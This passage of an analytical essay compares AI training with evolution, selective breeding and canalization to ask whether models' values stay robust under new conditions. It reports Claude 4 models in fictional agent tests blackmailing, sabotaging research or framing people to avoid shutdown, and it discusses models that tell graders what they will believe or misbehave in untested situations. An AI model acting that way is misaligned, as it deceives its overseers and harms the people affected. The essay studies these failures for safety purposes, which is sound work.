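The training recipe is the closest match to a line of descent. Developers try many variations on small models, keep those that score well, combine them and use the result as the starting point for the next round. Competitors copy what works. This outer selection has an advantage over evolution, because developers can find out why a run failed and change the recipe on purpose. They soon drop recipes that fail under an unlucky random seed. So current recipes are probably well buffered for what developers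 have selected for, such as low error and high test scores.

Rare failures are harder to select against, because a few trials can't reliably reveal them. Suppose that one recipe produces bad values in 1% of runs and another in 5%, and that a developer makes ten full-size runs with each. Even if the developer could recognise every failure, there is a 54% chance that neither recipe would produce one, leaving no basis for choosing between them. In a population of 500 animals, the same difference would mean about 25 failures per generation instead of 5, and selection could act on it immediately. Developers can run many more trials with small models, but these help only if bad values arise in small models for the same reasons as in large ones.

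### Training as selective breeding

A more hopeful proposal compares training with selective breeding. Natural selection favours whatever reproduces, whereas breeders choose which traits to favour and in what surroundings. Developers likewise choose the training text, the tasks and the scoring. Dogs are an obvious example, because humans bred them partly to get on with people. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves do, and most breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked.

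Training has some advantages over breeding. A breeder has to wait for a useful mutation, while gradient descent computes which way to move every weight. A language model can also produce a detailed description of what its developers want from it, whereas a dog's genome contains no description of an ideal companion. The model's description may or may not influence what it does.

The comparison's strength is that breeders can move the average. In the earlier example where one number stood for a system's values, a breeder who could read the number would keep the results closest to 1.0 and so raise the average from 0.7. This helps with aiming at the right outcome, which is different from buffering it, and breeding can do the first without the second. Hood and Cairns bred mice for high or low aggression and got the intended behaviour under the conditions in which they tested it, but the difference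 between the lines disappeared among males raised in groups.

Breeders also select on behaviour and can only hope that this selects for the disposition behind it. This works fairly well with dogs, because they live among people, who usually notice when one bites. But dogs have never had much power over their owners, so breeders haven't seen how they would use it. A dog with the intelligence and power to run the world might be very fond of people and still arrange things to suit dogs.

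Developers can select for values only as far as their tests can detect them. Suppose that half of a developer's candidate recipes yield honest models, while the other half yield models that say whatever a grader will believe. If a test passes every honest model and catches 80% of the others, then about 83% of the recipes that pass yield honest models. A second, equally sensitive test with unrelated blind spots would raise this to 96%. But repeating the first test for a hundred generations would leave the figure at 83%, because the dishonest models' recipes that passed once would pass every time. The figure could even fall, because developers vary their recipes between rounds, and any variation that helps a dishonest model pass would spread.

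So more generations of selection can't make up for a test that measures the wrong thing. Developers can choose the selection criterion, but how much that helps depends on how many independent ways they have to distinguish good values from behavior that only makes a model seem to have them.

### The same picture from breeding and from gradient descent

Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures, allows a direct test of whether a history of selection leaves a neural network better buffered than gradient descent would, which the simulated gene networks don't show. Each picture has its own small network, which takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. A user saw 15 pictures and chose the most appealing. The site then mutated and sometimes combined the networks of the chosen pictures to produce the next 15. Users published more than 10,000 results, which others could continue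 from.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) started with the evolved networks for three of these pictures: a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They rewrote each network in a layered form that performs the same calculation but suits gradient descent better. Then they replaced its weights with random ones and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the picture. The trained skull looks the same as the evolved one.

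The two networks respond very differently to changed weights. In the evolved skull, changing one particular weight opens the mouth and changing another makes an eye wink, while the rest of the face stays in order. In the trained skull, changing a weight distorts the picture and almost always breaks its symmetry. One weight in the evolved apple swings the stem around the top of the fruit. Weights in the trained apple often alter the stem, the body and the colour together. (The paper prints selected examples, but the researchers published the results for every weight.)

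Each neuron's output across all the pixels forms a picture, so the reason can be seen inside the networks. The evolved skull's neurons become symmetrical early on, so one mechanism draws both sides of the face. The trained network builds the two sides separately, and they match only in the final layer. Kumar and colleagues call the first arrangement a unified factored representation and the second a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that several mechanisms do a job that one could do, and "entangled" means that mechanisms that ought to be independent interfere with one another.

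The relation between the evolved skull's parts resists change, but the skull itself changes when its weights change, so this isn't canalization in the strict sense. Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017) use the word in a wider sense that includes this effect in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*. People's legs vary in length, for example, but a person's two legs rarely differ much from each other. In all 13 Picbreeder networks they examined closely, the researchers found connections that each controlled one recognisable feature. Some of these connections lasted for many generations. One that set the size of a keyhole in a picture of a doorknob still controlled a single object 61 generations later, and 35 generations after that it controlled the figure of a man. The researchers judged these effects by eye, although paid volunteers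 who didn't know the hypothesis labelled one of the networks in much the same way.

Picbreeder's users never saw the networks, so they can't have deliberately picked the modular ones. A plausible explanation is that pictures whose mutated offspring were still worth looking at left more descendants, which is how evolution is supposed to have tuned embryos. The statistical support for this is thin. Across 9,585 networks, the correlation between having a modular structure and leaving descendants was 0.026, which accounts for less than a tenth of one per cent of the variation. Some networks also didn't become modular. In the one that produces a picture called *Dolphin*, most connections alter the eye, the snout and the water at once.

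### Whether the generations made the difference

An older experiment suggests that generations of selection don't always make networks orderly. Woolley and Stanley (2011) ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm without its users, selecting networks by how closely their output resembled a fixed target picture. Kumar and colleagues report that the resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the original Picbreeder networks that drew the same pictures, which may be a sign of the same disorder.

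Huizinga and colleagues suggest that this happens because, when the target is fixed, evolution accumulates small mutations that each bring a few pixels closer to the target, and the network becomes a collection of local fixes. Users looking for something interesting prefer a mutation that changes a whole keyhole to one that changes some of its pixels. If this is right, the contrast between many generations and few is partly misplaced. Selection for a fixed result can produce a network that fails when disturbed, no matter how many generations the selection lasts, and most AI training aims at a fixed result.

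Kumar and colleagues note that their comparison could mislead if the trained network were orderly in combinations of neurons rather than in single ones. To check this, they changed weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how one divides up the network, and the contrast remained. The contrast also remained when they trained networks with the most common type of artificial neuron instead of the unusual mixture that Picbreeder used.

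A stronger objection is that larger scale might reduce the fracturing. A network trained on one skull is unlikely to learn that faces are symmetrical, but one trained on a million faces might, because using the symmetry would be more efficient. Kumar and colleagues accept that this could happen. They cite GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. Its successor, GPT-4, got both right. They point out that GPT-4 may have learned one general way to add, or separate methods for more kinds of object. Correct answers alone can't settle which, as the two skulls demonstrate. But a network that draws one picture is very different from a language model, so the skulls are weak evidence about how fractured a large model is.

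People's taste might also explain the result, since users chose pictures that made sense to them. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rerun of Picbreeder in which AI models that can interpret images chose the pictures. When the researchers changed the weights of a network that drew a skull, the picture changed fairly smoothly and mostly still looked like a skull. But no part of the network corresponded neatly to the mouth or the eyes. So the smoother response doesn't seem to depend on human judges, though the neat division into features might.

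Nor is gradient descent bound to produce the fractured kind. Do and colleagues measured something close to buffering. They changed each weight in turn and asked an image-reading model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. Their score is the share of weights that pass. Networks that they had thinned out by three standard methods scored zero on all three pictures. The researchers then tried removing neurons whose outputs nearly duplicated those of others and retraining what was left. This gave scores above zero for every picture, but only near a certain number of layers, which differed from picture to picture. (They also argue mathematically that tidy solutions become rarer as networks get wider. The argument is hard to rely on, because it puts the share of such solutions at about 0.3% for a three-part target at the best size, yet elsewhere assumes that almost every run at that size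 finds one.)

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the difference matters when training continues. They fine-tuned skull networks on only the area around the mouth, first to open the mouth and then to close it, and repeated this 30 times. The evolved network kept the rest of the face intact, while the trained one gradually spoiled it. The evolved network's structure protected it against changes that fitted that structure, but it also deteriorated badly when the new picture had an X painted across one side of the skull. Adding spare neurons to the evolved networks made them forget more, which is a little worrying for large models, since they have plenty of spare capacity.

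Lehman and Stanley then trained new networks with an extra penalty that pushed their internal organisation towards that of an evolved network. This reduced forgetting in three of the four tasks where the change fitted the evolved structure. Gradient descent can therefore produce a better-buffered network when somebody supplies a good model to imitate. Here the model came from Picbreeder, so the new networks were borrowing the results of its long history. (Stanley is also an author of the papers by Kumar and Huizinga, so much of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers.)

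Both networks produce a perfect skull, so a developer who judged only the finished picture would have no reason to prefer the evolved network. Picbreeder's users had better information because they saw a set of mutated offspring in each round. Developers could copy this by deliberately disturbing their models, for instance with altered weights, altered data or unwelcome fine-tuning, and keeping the training recipes whose models still behave as intended. This would select for buffering, and it could work far faster than evolution did. But it would protect only the behaviour that the tests can detect, and only against the disturbances that developers thought to try.

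## Familiar and unfamiliar disturbances

Evolution buffered development against disturbances that recurred over many generations. This buffering may fail against other disturbances, as it did when Gottlieb muted ducklings in the egg. An AI system may also meet conditions unlike any in its training, which counts against the transfer argument's assumption that the buffering in training can absorb any disturbance that occurs.

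### The price of protection against common disturbances

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999), Carlson and Doyle gave a reason to expect that a process that withstands many disturbances will be vulnerable to new ones. Their example is a forest on a 32-by-32 grid whose cells each hold a tree or are empty. When a spark lands on a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it through neighbouring cells. Empty cells produce no timber, but a closed line of them stops a fire. The aim is to have as many trees as possible left after a spark.

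Sparks in this forest are far more common in one corner than elsewhere. Carlson and Doyle started with an empty grid and added one tree at a time, always in the cell that gave the highest expected yield. The best forest this produced still has trees on more than 90% of its cells, on average, after a spark. Its firebreaks are concentrated in the corner where sparks are common, where they divide the trees into tiny patches. The safer regions have large patches with few breaks between them.

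If a forest is designed for one pattern of sparks and the sparks instead land evenly across the grid, many hit the large patches, and big fires become more common than small ones. A single tree growing in a firebreak also lets a fire through. A randomly planted forest yields much less timber, but the range of its fire sizes stays the same wherever the sparks land and despite small changes to the planting. Carlson and Doyle used the term "highly optimized tolerance" for systems that are robust to the disturbances they were designed for and hypersensitive to others. They stressed that the model does not describe any real forest, though they saw the same combination in computer networks, which can lose a router without much harm but are extremely sensitive to software bugs.

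A sum with only two kinds of disturbance, simpler than the forest, brings out the same trade-off. Let p be how often each kind occurs and r the amount of protection against it, and suppose that doubling the protection halves the harm. The expected loss is then

L = p₁/r₁ + p₂/r₂, with r₁ + r₂ = 1

Because the second equation limits total protection, more against one disturbance leaves less against the other. Moving a tiny amount d of protection from the second disturbance to the first lowers the first term by p₁d/r₁² and raises the second by p₂d/r₂². At the best division these changes cancel, so p₁/r₁² = p₂/r₂², and each r is proportional to the square root of its p.

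Suppose the frequencies are 0.99 and 0.01. The common disturbance is 99 times as frequent, so it gets about ten times as much protection, and the expected loss is about 1.2. If the frequencies swap after the protection is in place, the expected loss rises to about 10.9.

| How the protection was chosen | Share against the common / the rare disturbance | Loss if frequencies stay the same | Loss if they swap |
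|---|---|---|---|
| Best if nothing changes | 91% / 9% | 1.2 | 10.9 |
| Best given a 10% chance of a swap | 74% / 26% | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Equal | 50% / 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Equal protection does better on average than the top row once the chance of a swap exceeds about 8%. But natural selection cannot take that chance into account before a swap has happened. A disturbance that has never occurred has a frequency of zero, so it gets no protection, and in this calculation the loss when it first occurs has no limit.

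That last result is partly an artefact of the formula, which also assumes that each unit of protection works against only one disturbance. But a thick skull protects against falls, kicks and falling branches, including branches from a tree that no ancestor encountered. Much therefore depends on whether protection against familiar disturbances also works against new ones.

### Hidden variation in fruit flies

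A disturbance may also damage the buffering itself. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) points out that an organism can be highly robust to changes in its environment yet die easily when a microbe, poison or injury damages the mechanism that keeps it robust. Experiments on the protein Hsp90 provide a less drastic example. Hsp90 helps other proteins, including many that carry signals in a developing embryo, fold into their working shapes.

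In 1998 Suzannah Rutherford and Susan Lindquist impaired Hsp90 in fruit flies, using mutations in some and a drug in others. Some of the flies grew up with malformed wings, legs, eyes or bristles. Lindquist told Harvard Magazine that flies from England had strange legs and flies from California had strange eyestalks. Random damage should have produced much the same malformations in both populations, so they had apparently carried different genetic variants all along, which had no visible effect while Hsp90 was working normally. Biologists call this cryptic genetic variation. When Rutherford and Lindquist bred from the abnormal flies for several generations, the abnormalities appeared even in flies whose Hsp90 worked properly.

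Flies do not normally inherit a shortage of Hsp90. In *Hsp90 is important for fecundity, longevity, and buffering of cryptic deleterious variation*, Chen and Wagner (2012) examined more than 4,500 flies from 42 populations around the world and found that DNA insertions that reduce the gene's activity were rare.

*Modifiers of the Genotype–Phenotype Map* reports that biologists at first took Hsp90 to be a buffer that suppresses the effects of genetic variation in general, and that similar results in cress plants and yeast encouraged this view. But *Evidence for an Epigenetic Mechanism by which Hsp90 Acts as a Capacitor* (2002) reports that abnormalities also appear in flies that are almost genetically identical, so differences in their genes can't account for all of the hidden variation.

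An experiment on yeast raises a more serious problem. In *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90*, Geiler-Samerotte, Zhu and colleagues (2016) tested whether Hsp90 hides the effects of mutations in general or only of those that survive in nature. They used 94 lines of yeast that earlier researchers had grown from one ancestor for about 2,000 generations, repeatedly restarting each line from a single randomly chosen colony so that even harmful mutations could persist. They photographed the cells with and without a drug that blocks Hsp90, and measured features such as the position of the nucleus and the angle of a growing bud.

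Hsp90 tended to reduce the effects of genetic differences in natural populations, but to increase them in the lines that had experienced little selection. The researchers suggest that selection quickly removes mutations with harmful visible effects and leaves those that Hsp90 happens to hide, which makes Hsp90 look like a general buffer in nature. Other species also show effects in both directions. *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* describes a worm mutation that does less damage to embryos with plenty of Hsp90, and a disease-causing fungus in which lowering Hsp90 activity reduces the number of mutants that resist a drug.

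If the yeast result holds more widely, some of the reliability seen in wild animals depends on which mutations remain in them, and is little evidence of how they would respond to a new one. Similarly, if an AI company fixes every failure it finds in testing, its model will look well buffered as long as people use it in conditions similar to the tests.

### Development that suits conditions it has never met

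Evolved development might still handle unfamiliar disturbances, because they may share regularities with familiar ones. Trained machine learning systems often handle new examples for this reason.

Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *How Evolution Learns to Generalise*, tested this with simulated gene networks. They drew each phenotype as an insect with four parts, such as front wings and halteres. Each part had two working forms (front wings, for example, could be present or absent), which makes 16 possible insects. Selection favoured only three of these, switching from one to another as the environment changed at regular intervals. The researchers then started the evolved network from random levels of gene activity and recorded which insects it produced.

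When the environment changed every couple of generations, development produced a compromise that matched none of the three insects. When it changed once in about four million generations, development produced the first insect whatever the starting levels. At intermediate speeds, development could produce all three, along with three others that selection had never favoured. But it produced the familiar insects much more often than the new ones, and no speed of switching led to a network that produced the whole family.

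As the simulation went on, the network's match to past environments kept improving while its match to the full family began to get worse. This is what machine learning researchers call overfitting, in which a system learns the accidental details of its examples at the expense of what the examples have in common. Kouvaris and colleagues then borrowed some standard remedies. Adding noise to the environments delayed the overfitting, and a penalty on strong connections between genes stopped the decline. A penalty on the number of connections worked best. With it, the network produced all 16 insects, though selection had favoured only three. (When the penalty was too large, the network learned nothing at all.)

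So a process shaped by particular disturbances may also withstand others. Sparse connections helped because a network with few connections can still store what makes a working wing, but can't easily store accidental facts, such as that a certain pair of wings has always come with a certain pair of antennae.

However, the new insects were all new combinations of familiar parts. The experiment gives no evidence that the network could have produced a working part that selection had never favoured. The researchers also knew the whole family in advance, so they could tell which strength of penalty worked best. A developer who doesn't know the future conditions can't check this.

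In these simulations, generalising means being able to produce different insects, and Kouvaris and colleagues treat canalization as an obstacle to it. The comparison with values needs adjusting because a developer wants a model's values to stay the same in new conditions, even though the behaviour that expresses them has to change. An honest adviser and an honest accountant, for example, do different work. The model should carry over what the cases have in common, but it may not have learned this if it has only memorised the right responses.

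### What changes between training and use

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained and those in which people use it. For a language model, almost any of these conditions can shift. Users bring requests, languages and personal crises that were not in the training data. Companies connect the model to email accounts, payment systems and other AI models. A task may last days instead of minutes, with no person reading each step. Some users look for inputs that make the model misbehave.

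The models' abilities change as well. Pachocki (2026) recalls in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI saw its first convincing results with reasoning models in mid-2023. Three years later, such models could operate computers, work with one another and carry out research projects. Checking in 2023 that a chatbot gave honest answers would have revealed little about what a successor might do with a day's access to a company's files.

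Growing capability differs from a hot summer because it changes the system as well as its surroundings. As models take on harder work, they face more questions that no grader can answer, so the dispositions "tell the truth" and "say what a grader will believe" lead to different answers more often, even if neither disposition has changed. This may be why someone can be pleased with today's models and still worry about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) judges most current language models to be pretty well aligned but is seriously worried about future ones.

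Some situations are also too dangerous to use for training. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses "dangerous inputs" to mean contexts in which an AI could really succeed in going rogue. Developers cannot safely collect failures in these contexts and correct them one by one, because a single failure might be the disaster they were trying to prevent. They have to train the model in safe situations and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to the dangerous ones.

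### Training that carried over and training that did not

In one family of tests, Anthropic's Claude models work as agents in a fictional company, where they can blackmail someone, sabotage a rival's research or frame a person for a crime to reach their goal or avoid being shut down. Claude 4 models sometimes did these things. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of the training meant to make Claude 4 behave well used ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools. That had been enough while people mostly chatted with the models. The researchers think that in the new setting, the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories often do.

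Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious remedy of training on cases much like the test. They generated thousands of such scenarios, kept the responses in which the model resisted temptation, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They then tried responses in which the model also reasoned about its values. Finally, they tried quite different material, in which a person faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get round a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the model gives advice. The amounts below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

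| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with reasoning about values | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising people on dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thirty million tokens of correct behaviour in almost the same situation made surprisingly little difference. Training on the advice worked as well as the largest set of practice scenarios with about one twenty-eighth of the data, even though the model no longer faced the temptation itself. The quality of the advice also mattered, as misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why).

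The models in the last two rows of the table look equally good, but they differed in a separate audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that was trained on scenarios like the test, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call training on such scenarios risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general.

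In one experiment, training on material even further from the test, documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave admirably, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This is encouraging evidence that principles can carry over even when examples of correct behaviour do not.

It is less clear how far the advice had to generalize. It differs from the test in form, but both concern the temptation to break rules or escape oversight to achieve a goal. This is similar to the case of the simulated insects, where familiar parts appeared in new combinations. The researchers also say that their tests cover a finite set of failures, that they worked mainly with small and mid-sized models, and that they don't fully understand why the methods work.

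Narrow training in bad behaviour can make a model behave worse in unrelated areas. Researchers at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour also spreads in reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI新论文* (2026), 5% of one model's training data consisted of realistic conversations in which it was rewarded for 15 traits, such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, in 12 fields including medicine and law. A second model was trained on the standard data alone, with the same amount of computing.

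Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, summarise the result as broad improvement across several alignment tests. They repeated the experiment with their own data on a small open model, which also improved in fields left out of its training. Their results with other models were much weaker, perhaps because the data wasn't good enough for those models or because the models had less room to improve. The same recipe can therefore work much better on one model than on another, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that training has deep valleys leading to good values.

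Developers can sometimes get good behaviour to carry over, but the record seems mixed and they can't yet assume that it will. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, because Kutasov and colleagues reported the best methods they found after trying many, while Lindsey described what commonly happens.

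### Choosing disturbances in advance

Unlike evolution, developers can think about what their models will meet next year and create a version of it today. Even a vague suspicion about the future can help a lot. In the sum with two disturbances, planning for a 10% chance of a swap raises the ordinary loss only from 1.2 to 1.4, but cuts the loss after a swap from 10.9 to 3.8.

This kind of preparation can also take little effort. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions to some of the conversations they used for reinforcement learning. The model never needed the tools, and a person was still present in every conversation, yet the model's behaviour on the agent tests improved faster. The benefits of the documents, the advice and the varied conversations also added up, so the methods did not seem to divide up a fixed amount of protection, contrary to what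 the sum assumes.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had used to develop them. But researchers already knew how to measure these failures, and a model several times larger does not necessarily face a new kind of situation.

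Developers can plan only for disturbances that somebody thinks of. Once they have trained a model on one of these, its good behaviour in that situation is much weaker evidence about how it will behave in the others, so they need to hold some back for testing. If the model behaves well in 300 held-back situations, picked at random from a long list, the developers can be about 95% confident that it would misbehave in no more than 1% of the situations on the list. They can't draw such a definite conclusion about situations they haven't listed.

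It is also getting harder to tell why a model passed. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers who can't read a model's reasoning are less likely to notice when it behaved well for a reason that won't apply elsewhere. Lindsey's team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly, which may partly make up for the missing written reasoning.

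Developers could also test each model thoroughly before giving it slightly more freedom or building a slightly more capable one. Each new situation would then be close to one in which they had already seen the model behave well. This helps if behaviour changes gradually as capability grows. But small changes may have large effects, as in Carlson and Doyle's forest model, where one extra tree in a firebreak can let a fire into a whole new patch.

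## Outcomes that survive because development can reach them

Protection against disturbances only helps if training arrives at the right values in the first place. Animal development nearly always produces a working animal because lineages whose embryos could not build their bodies dependably have died out. Developers, by contrast, chose human values as a target without knowing whether gradient descent could reach them. The success of embryos therefore gives little support to the transfer argument's assumption that training reaches the outcome its developers intend.

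### Judging from survivors

Suppose development could reliably reach only 5% of complex outcomes, and every lineage with any other outcome died out. A biologist who examined a thousand surviving species would find that all of them develop reliably, but would find the same if the figure were 95%. The survey would therefore show that development can reliably reach some complex outcomes, but not that it can reach most of them. Someone who picked a complex outcome at random would still have only a 5% chance of picking a reachable one.

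Real extinction is less strict than this. Let q be the share of outcomes that development can buffer, and let s be the chance that a lineage survives without buffering, relative to the chance for a lineage with it. The share of surviving species that develop reliably is then

q / (q + (1 − q)s)

If s is 1 in 1,000, this is 98% when q is 5% and 99.9% when q is 50%, so a tenfold difference in q changes what the biologist sees by less than two percentage points.

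Estimating q requires counting the outcomes that could have existed but don't, which is possible for simulated gene networks but not for whole animals. *Phenotype selection due to mutational robustness* (Kikuchi, 2024) used networks of 40 genes and 120 connections. A network scored well if an incoming signal greatly raised its output. When the signal stopped, the output fell again in some networks but stayed high in others, called one-way switches.

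Kikuchi compared evolved networks with a random sample of networks that scored equally well. One-way switches dominated the random sample at the highest scores, but evolution strongly suppressed them. These switches did the task just as well, but tended to have more connections whose loss would ruin the response. In the most fragile one, 109 of the 120 connections were essential. Anyone who had seen only the evolved networks would have thought that high-scoring networks are usually robust.

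### Simple and frequent outcomes

This kind of count is also possible for some molecules, such as RNA, a chain of four kinds of unit that folds up as the units pair with one another. In *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021) used a computer to predict how natural and random chains fold, and sorted the results into broad shapes. For chains of 126 units, about a trillion shapes are possible, but the 14,318 natural chains in their database took only 68 of them.

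A million random chains were enough to produce all 68, even though there are about 7 × 10⁷⁵ possible chains of that length. The shapes that were common among random chains were also common in nature, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.95 at the six lengths tested. Natural selection played no part in the random sample, yet the sample predicted what nature contains. (A finer description of the shapes makes them harder to find. For chains of 55 units, finding all the natural shapes took about ten thousand random chains at the coarsest level of detail and ten million at the finest.)

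This happens because some shapes result from vastly more chains than others. In *The Arrival of the Frequent*, Schaper and Louis (2014) found that the time evolution takes to discover an outcome is roughly inversely proportional to the outcome's frequency. If one chain in a thousand folds into shape A and one in a billion folds into shape B, then B takes about a million times as long to appear. By then the population may have settled on A, even if B would have worked better. Dingle and colleagues call this a "findability constraint".

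Frequent outcomes also tend to be simple. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, simulated square tiles that stick together according to rules in a genome. There are 13,079,255 possible shapes made of 16 tiles, and the researchers made all of them equally fit. The 17 most symmetrical shapes, just over a millionth of the total, made up about 30% of the outcomes. A symmetrical shape needs fewer instructions, because one instruction can serve several parts, and this leaves the rest of the genome free to vary. The researchers express the bias as an upper limit:

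P ≤ 2^(−aK − b)

Here P is the chance that a random genome produces an outcome, K is roughly the length of the outcome's shortest description, and a and b are constants that depend on the system. Each unit of added length lowers the upper limit on P by a constant factor. Simple outcomes also withstand mutations better, because the genomes one mutation away are more likely to produce the same outcome. So the outcomes that evolution finds easily are often also easy to buffer.

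It is less clear how much this matters for whole bodies. Johnston and colleagues cite evidence that mutations make teeth simpler more often than more complex, but think the bias may be weak for traits that many genes affect. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports such a bias in biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins devised to illustrate evolution, but says that clear evidence from real development will be harder to get. *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings* reports a contrary result, that wings did not evolve faster in the directions in which development varies most.

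Training seems to have a similar bias. Johnston and colleagues cite evidence that networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, and that gradient descent finds these functions about as often as random sampling would. If this also holds for large language models, training will favour simple dispositions among those that fit the data, seemingly making it less likely to produce values with many parts.

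How easily training can reach an outcome depends on what the network already contains. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, define reachability as the probability of arriving at an outcome from specified starting conditions. Post-training starts from a model trained on an enormous amount of text about honesty. Making that model honest might therefore require only a small change, although specifying honesty to a network with random weights would take a very long description. But making the model say what a grader will believe might also require only a small change.

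### Why the position of the target matters

An outcome that is easy to reach can still be hard to protect from mutation. Rünneburger and Le Rouzic (2016), in *Why and how genetic canalization evolves in gene regulatory networks*, simulated networks much like Siegal and Bergman's, but made it easier for a gene to settle at an intermediate level of activity between 0 and 1. Selection favoured a level of 0.5 in two of each network's six genes and did not act on the other four. After populations of 5,000 individuals had evolved for 10,000 generations, the researchers introduced random mutations and measured how much each gene's level changed.

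The two selected genes reached levels close to 0.5 within a few hundred generations, but they never became well buffered against mutations. Even at the end, random mutations changed their levels with a standard deviation of about 0.08, compared with about 0.004 for the unselected genes. When the researchers instead selected one gene for a level of 0 and another for a level of 1, both became very well buffered.

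The reason lies in how a gene responds to the others. With the researchers' standard settings,

level = 1 / (1 + 4e^(−x/0.16))

where x is the total influence of the other genes. When x is about 0.22, the level is 0.5 and the curve is steep, so losing 0.1 of influence lowers the level to 0.35. When x is 2, the level is practically 1, and losing half of the influence still leaves it at 0.99. A gene that has to be fully on can accumulate far more activation than it needs, so that no single activator is essential. A gene that has to stay at 0.5 can't do this, because each extra activator would push it past the target.

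Buffering also increased when genes that were not under selection stopped influencing the genes that were, because mutations in the unselected genes then did no harm. When selection held all six genes at intermediate levels, there were no unselected genes, and hardly any buffering evolved.

Larger and more frequent mutations produced much stronger buffering, which at the extreme cut the effect of a mutation by a factor of about 60. But most of this improvement was in the unselected genes, so it did little for the genes under selection.

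Rünneburger and Le Rouzic point out that earlier studies mostly selected for extreme levels of gene expression, and so probably overestimated how general canalization is. The same problem affects Siegal and Bergman's simulations, in which genes were almost always fully on or fully off. This makes their finding that buffering appears without selection for a particular outcome less reassuring than it looked.

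Some values resemble a gene that has to be fully on. If developers want a model never to help anyone make a biological weapon, they can train for this in many overlapping ways, and overshooting does fairly little harm. Many everyday values are more like a gene that has to stay at 0.5, halfway between off and fully on. An adviser has to weigh what people want against what is good for them. More training toward what is good for them makes a model preachy, and more toward what they want makes it flattering. If the comparison holds, absolute rules should survive disturbances better than balanced judgement does.

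The comparison may be too pessimistic, though, because a model has far more than one setting. It could produce balanced behaviour from many sharp distinctions, for example by always answering a nurse's question about a dose and always refusing someone who has just threatened to poison a relative. Each distinction could be well buffered against disturbance, so that only cases near the boundary would be sensitive to it.

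### Whether human values are a random target

The 5% chance in the earlier example applies to a target drawn at random, but human values are not a random target. Billions of people have acquired them, largely by learning, so at least one learning process can reach them about as well as people do. How much this improves the odds for AI depends on how similar that process is to gradient descent.

Suppose that gradient descent can reach 5% of complex targets, and that people can learn 90% of those targets but only 10% of the rest. Then a target that people can learn has a 32% chance of being reachable by gradient descent. If people could learn only 2% of the targets that gradient descent can't reach, the chance would be 70%. If whether people can learn a target were unrelated to whether gradient descent can reach it, the chance would still be 5%.

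Culture may have made human values easier to learn, too. The cognitive scientists Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater argue that this happened to language. They say children learn languages easily because languages have adapted to children, as words and constructions that learners struggled with tended not to get passed on. Moral rules may have a similar history, since a rule that each generation misunderstood would disappear or turn into one that people could learn. Human values would then resemble body plans more than the disanalogy suggests, because both would have survived partly by being outcomes that development could reach.

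Language is a hopeful example. Languages survived because human children could learn them, yet gradient descent also learns them extremely well. But a model learns a language by predicting text, and training can check each prediction against the word that actually came next. Developers have no comparable record of the right way to act.

Learnability is also a poor guide to whether a value is good, since people easily pass on grudges and contempt for outsiders. Developers may want a model to care about strangers and animals more than the average person does, and that care varies a lot between people. Culture has also had no chance to filter rules for situations nobody has been in, such as how a mind that runs as a million copies should use its influence.

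### Describing a value and acting on it

A model also learns about values directly, from what people have written. Someone listing the features of a face might forget the nostrils, but a network trained on photographs would not. Similarly, a model that has read millions of stories and arguments is unlikely to miss the importance of consent. This weakens the old worry that developers would leave something essential out of a written definition of human values.

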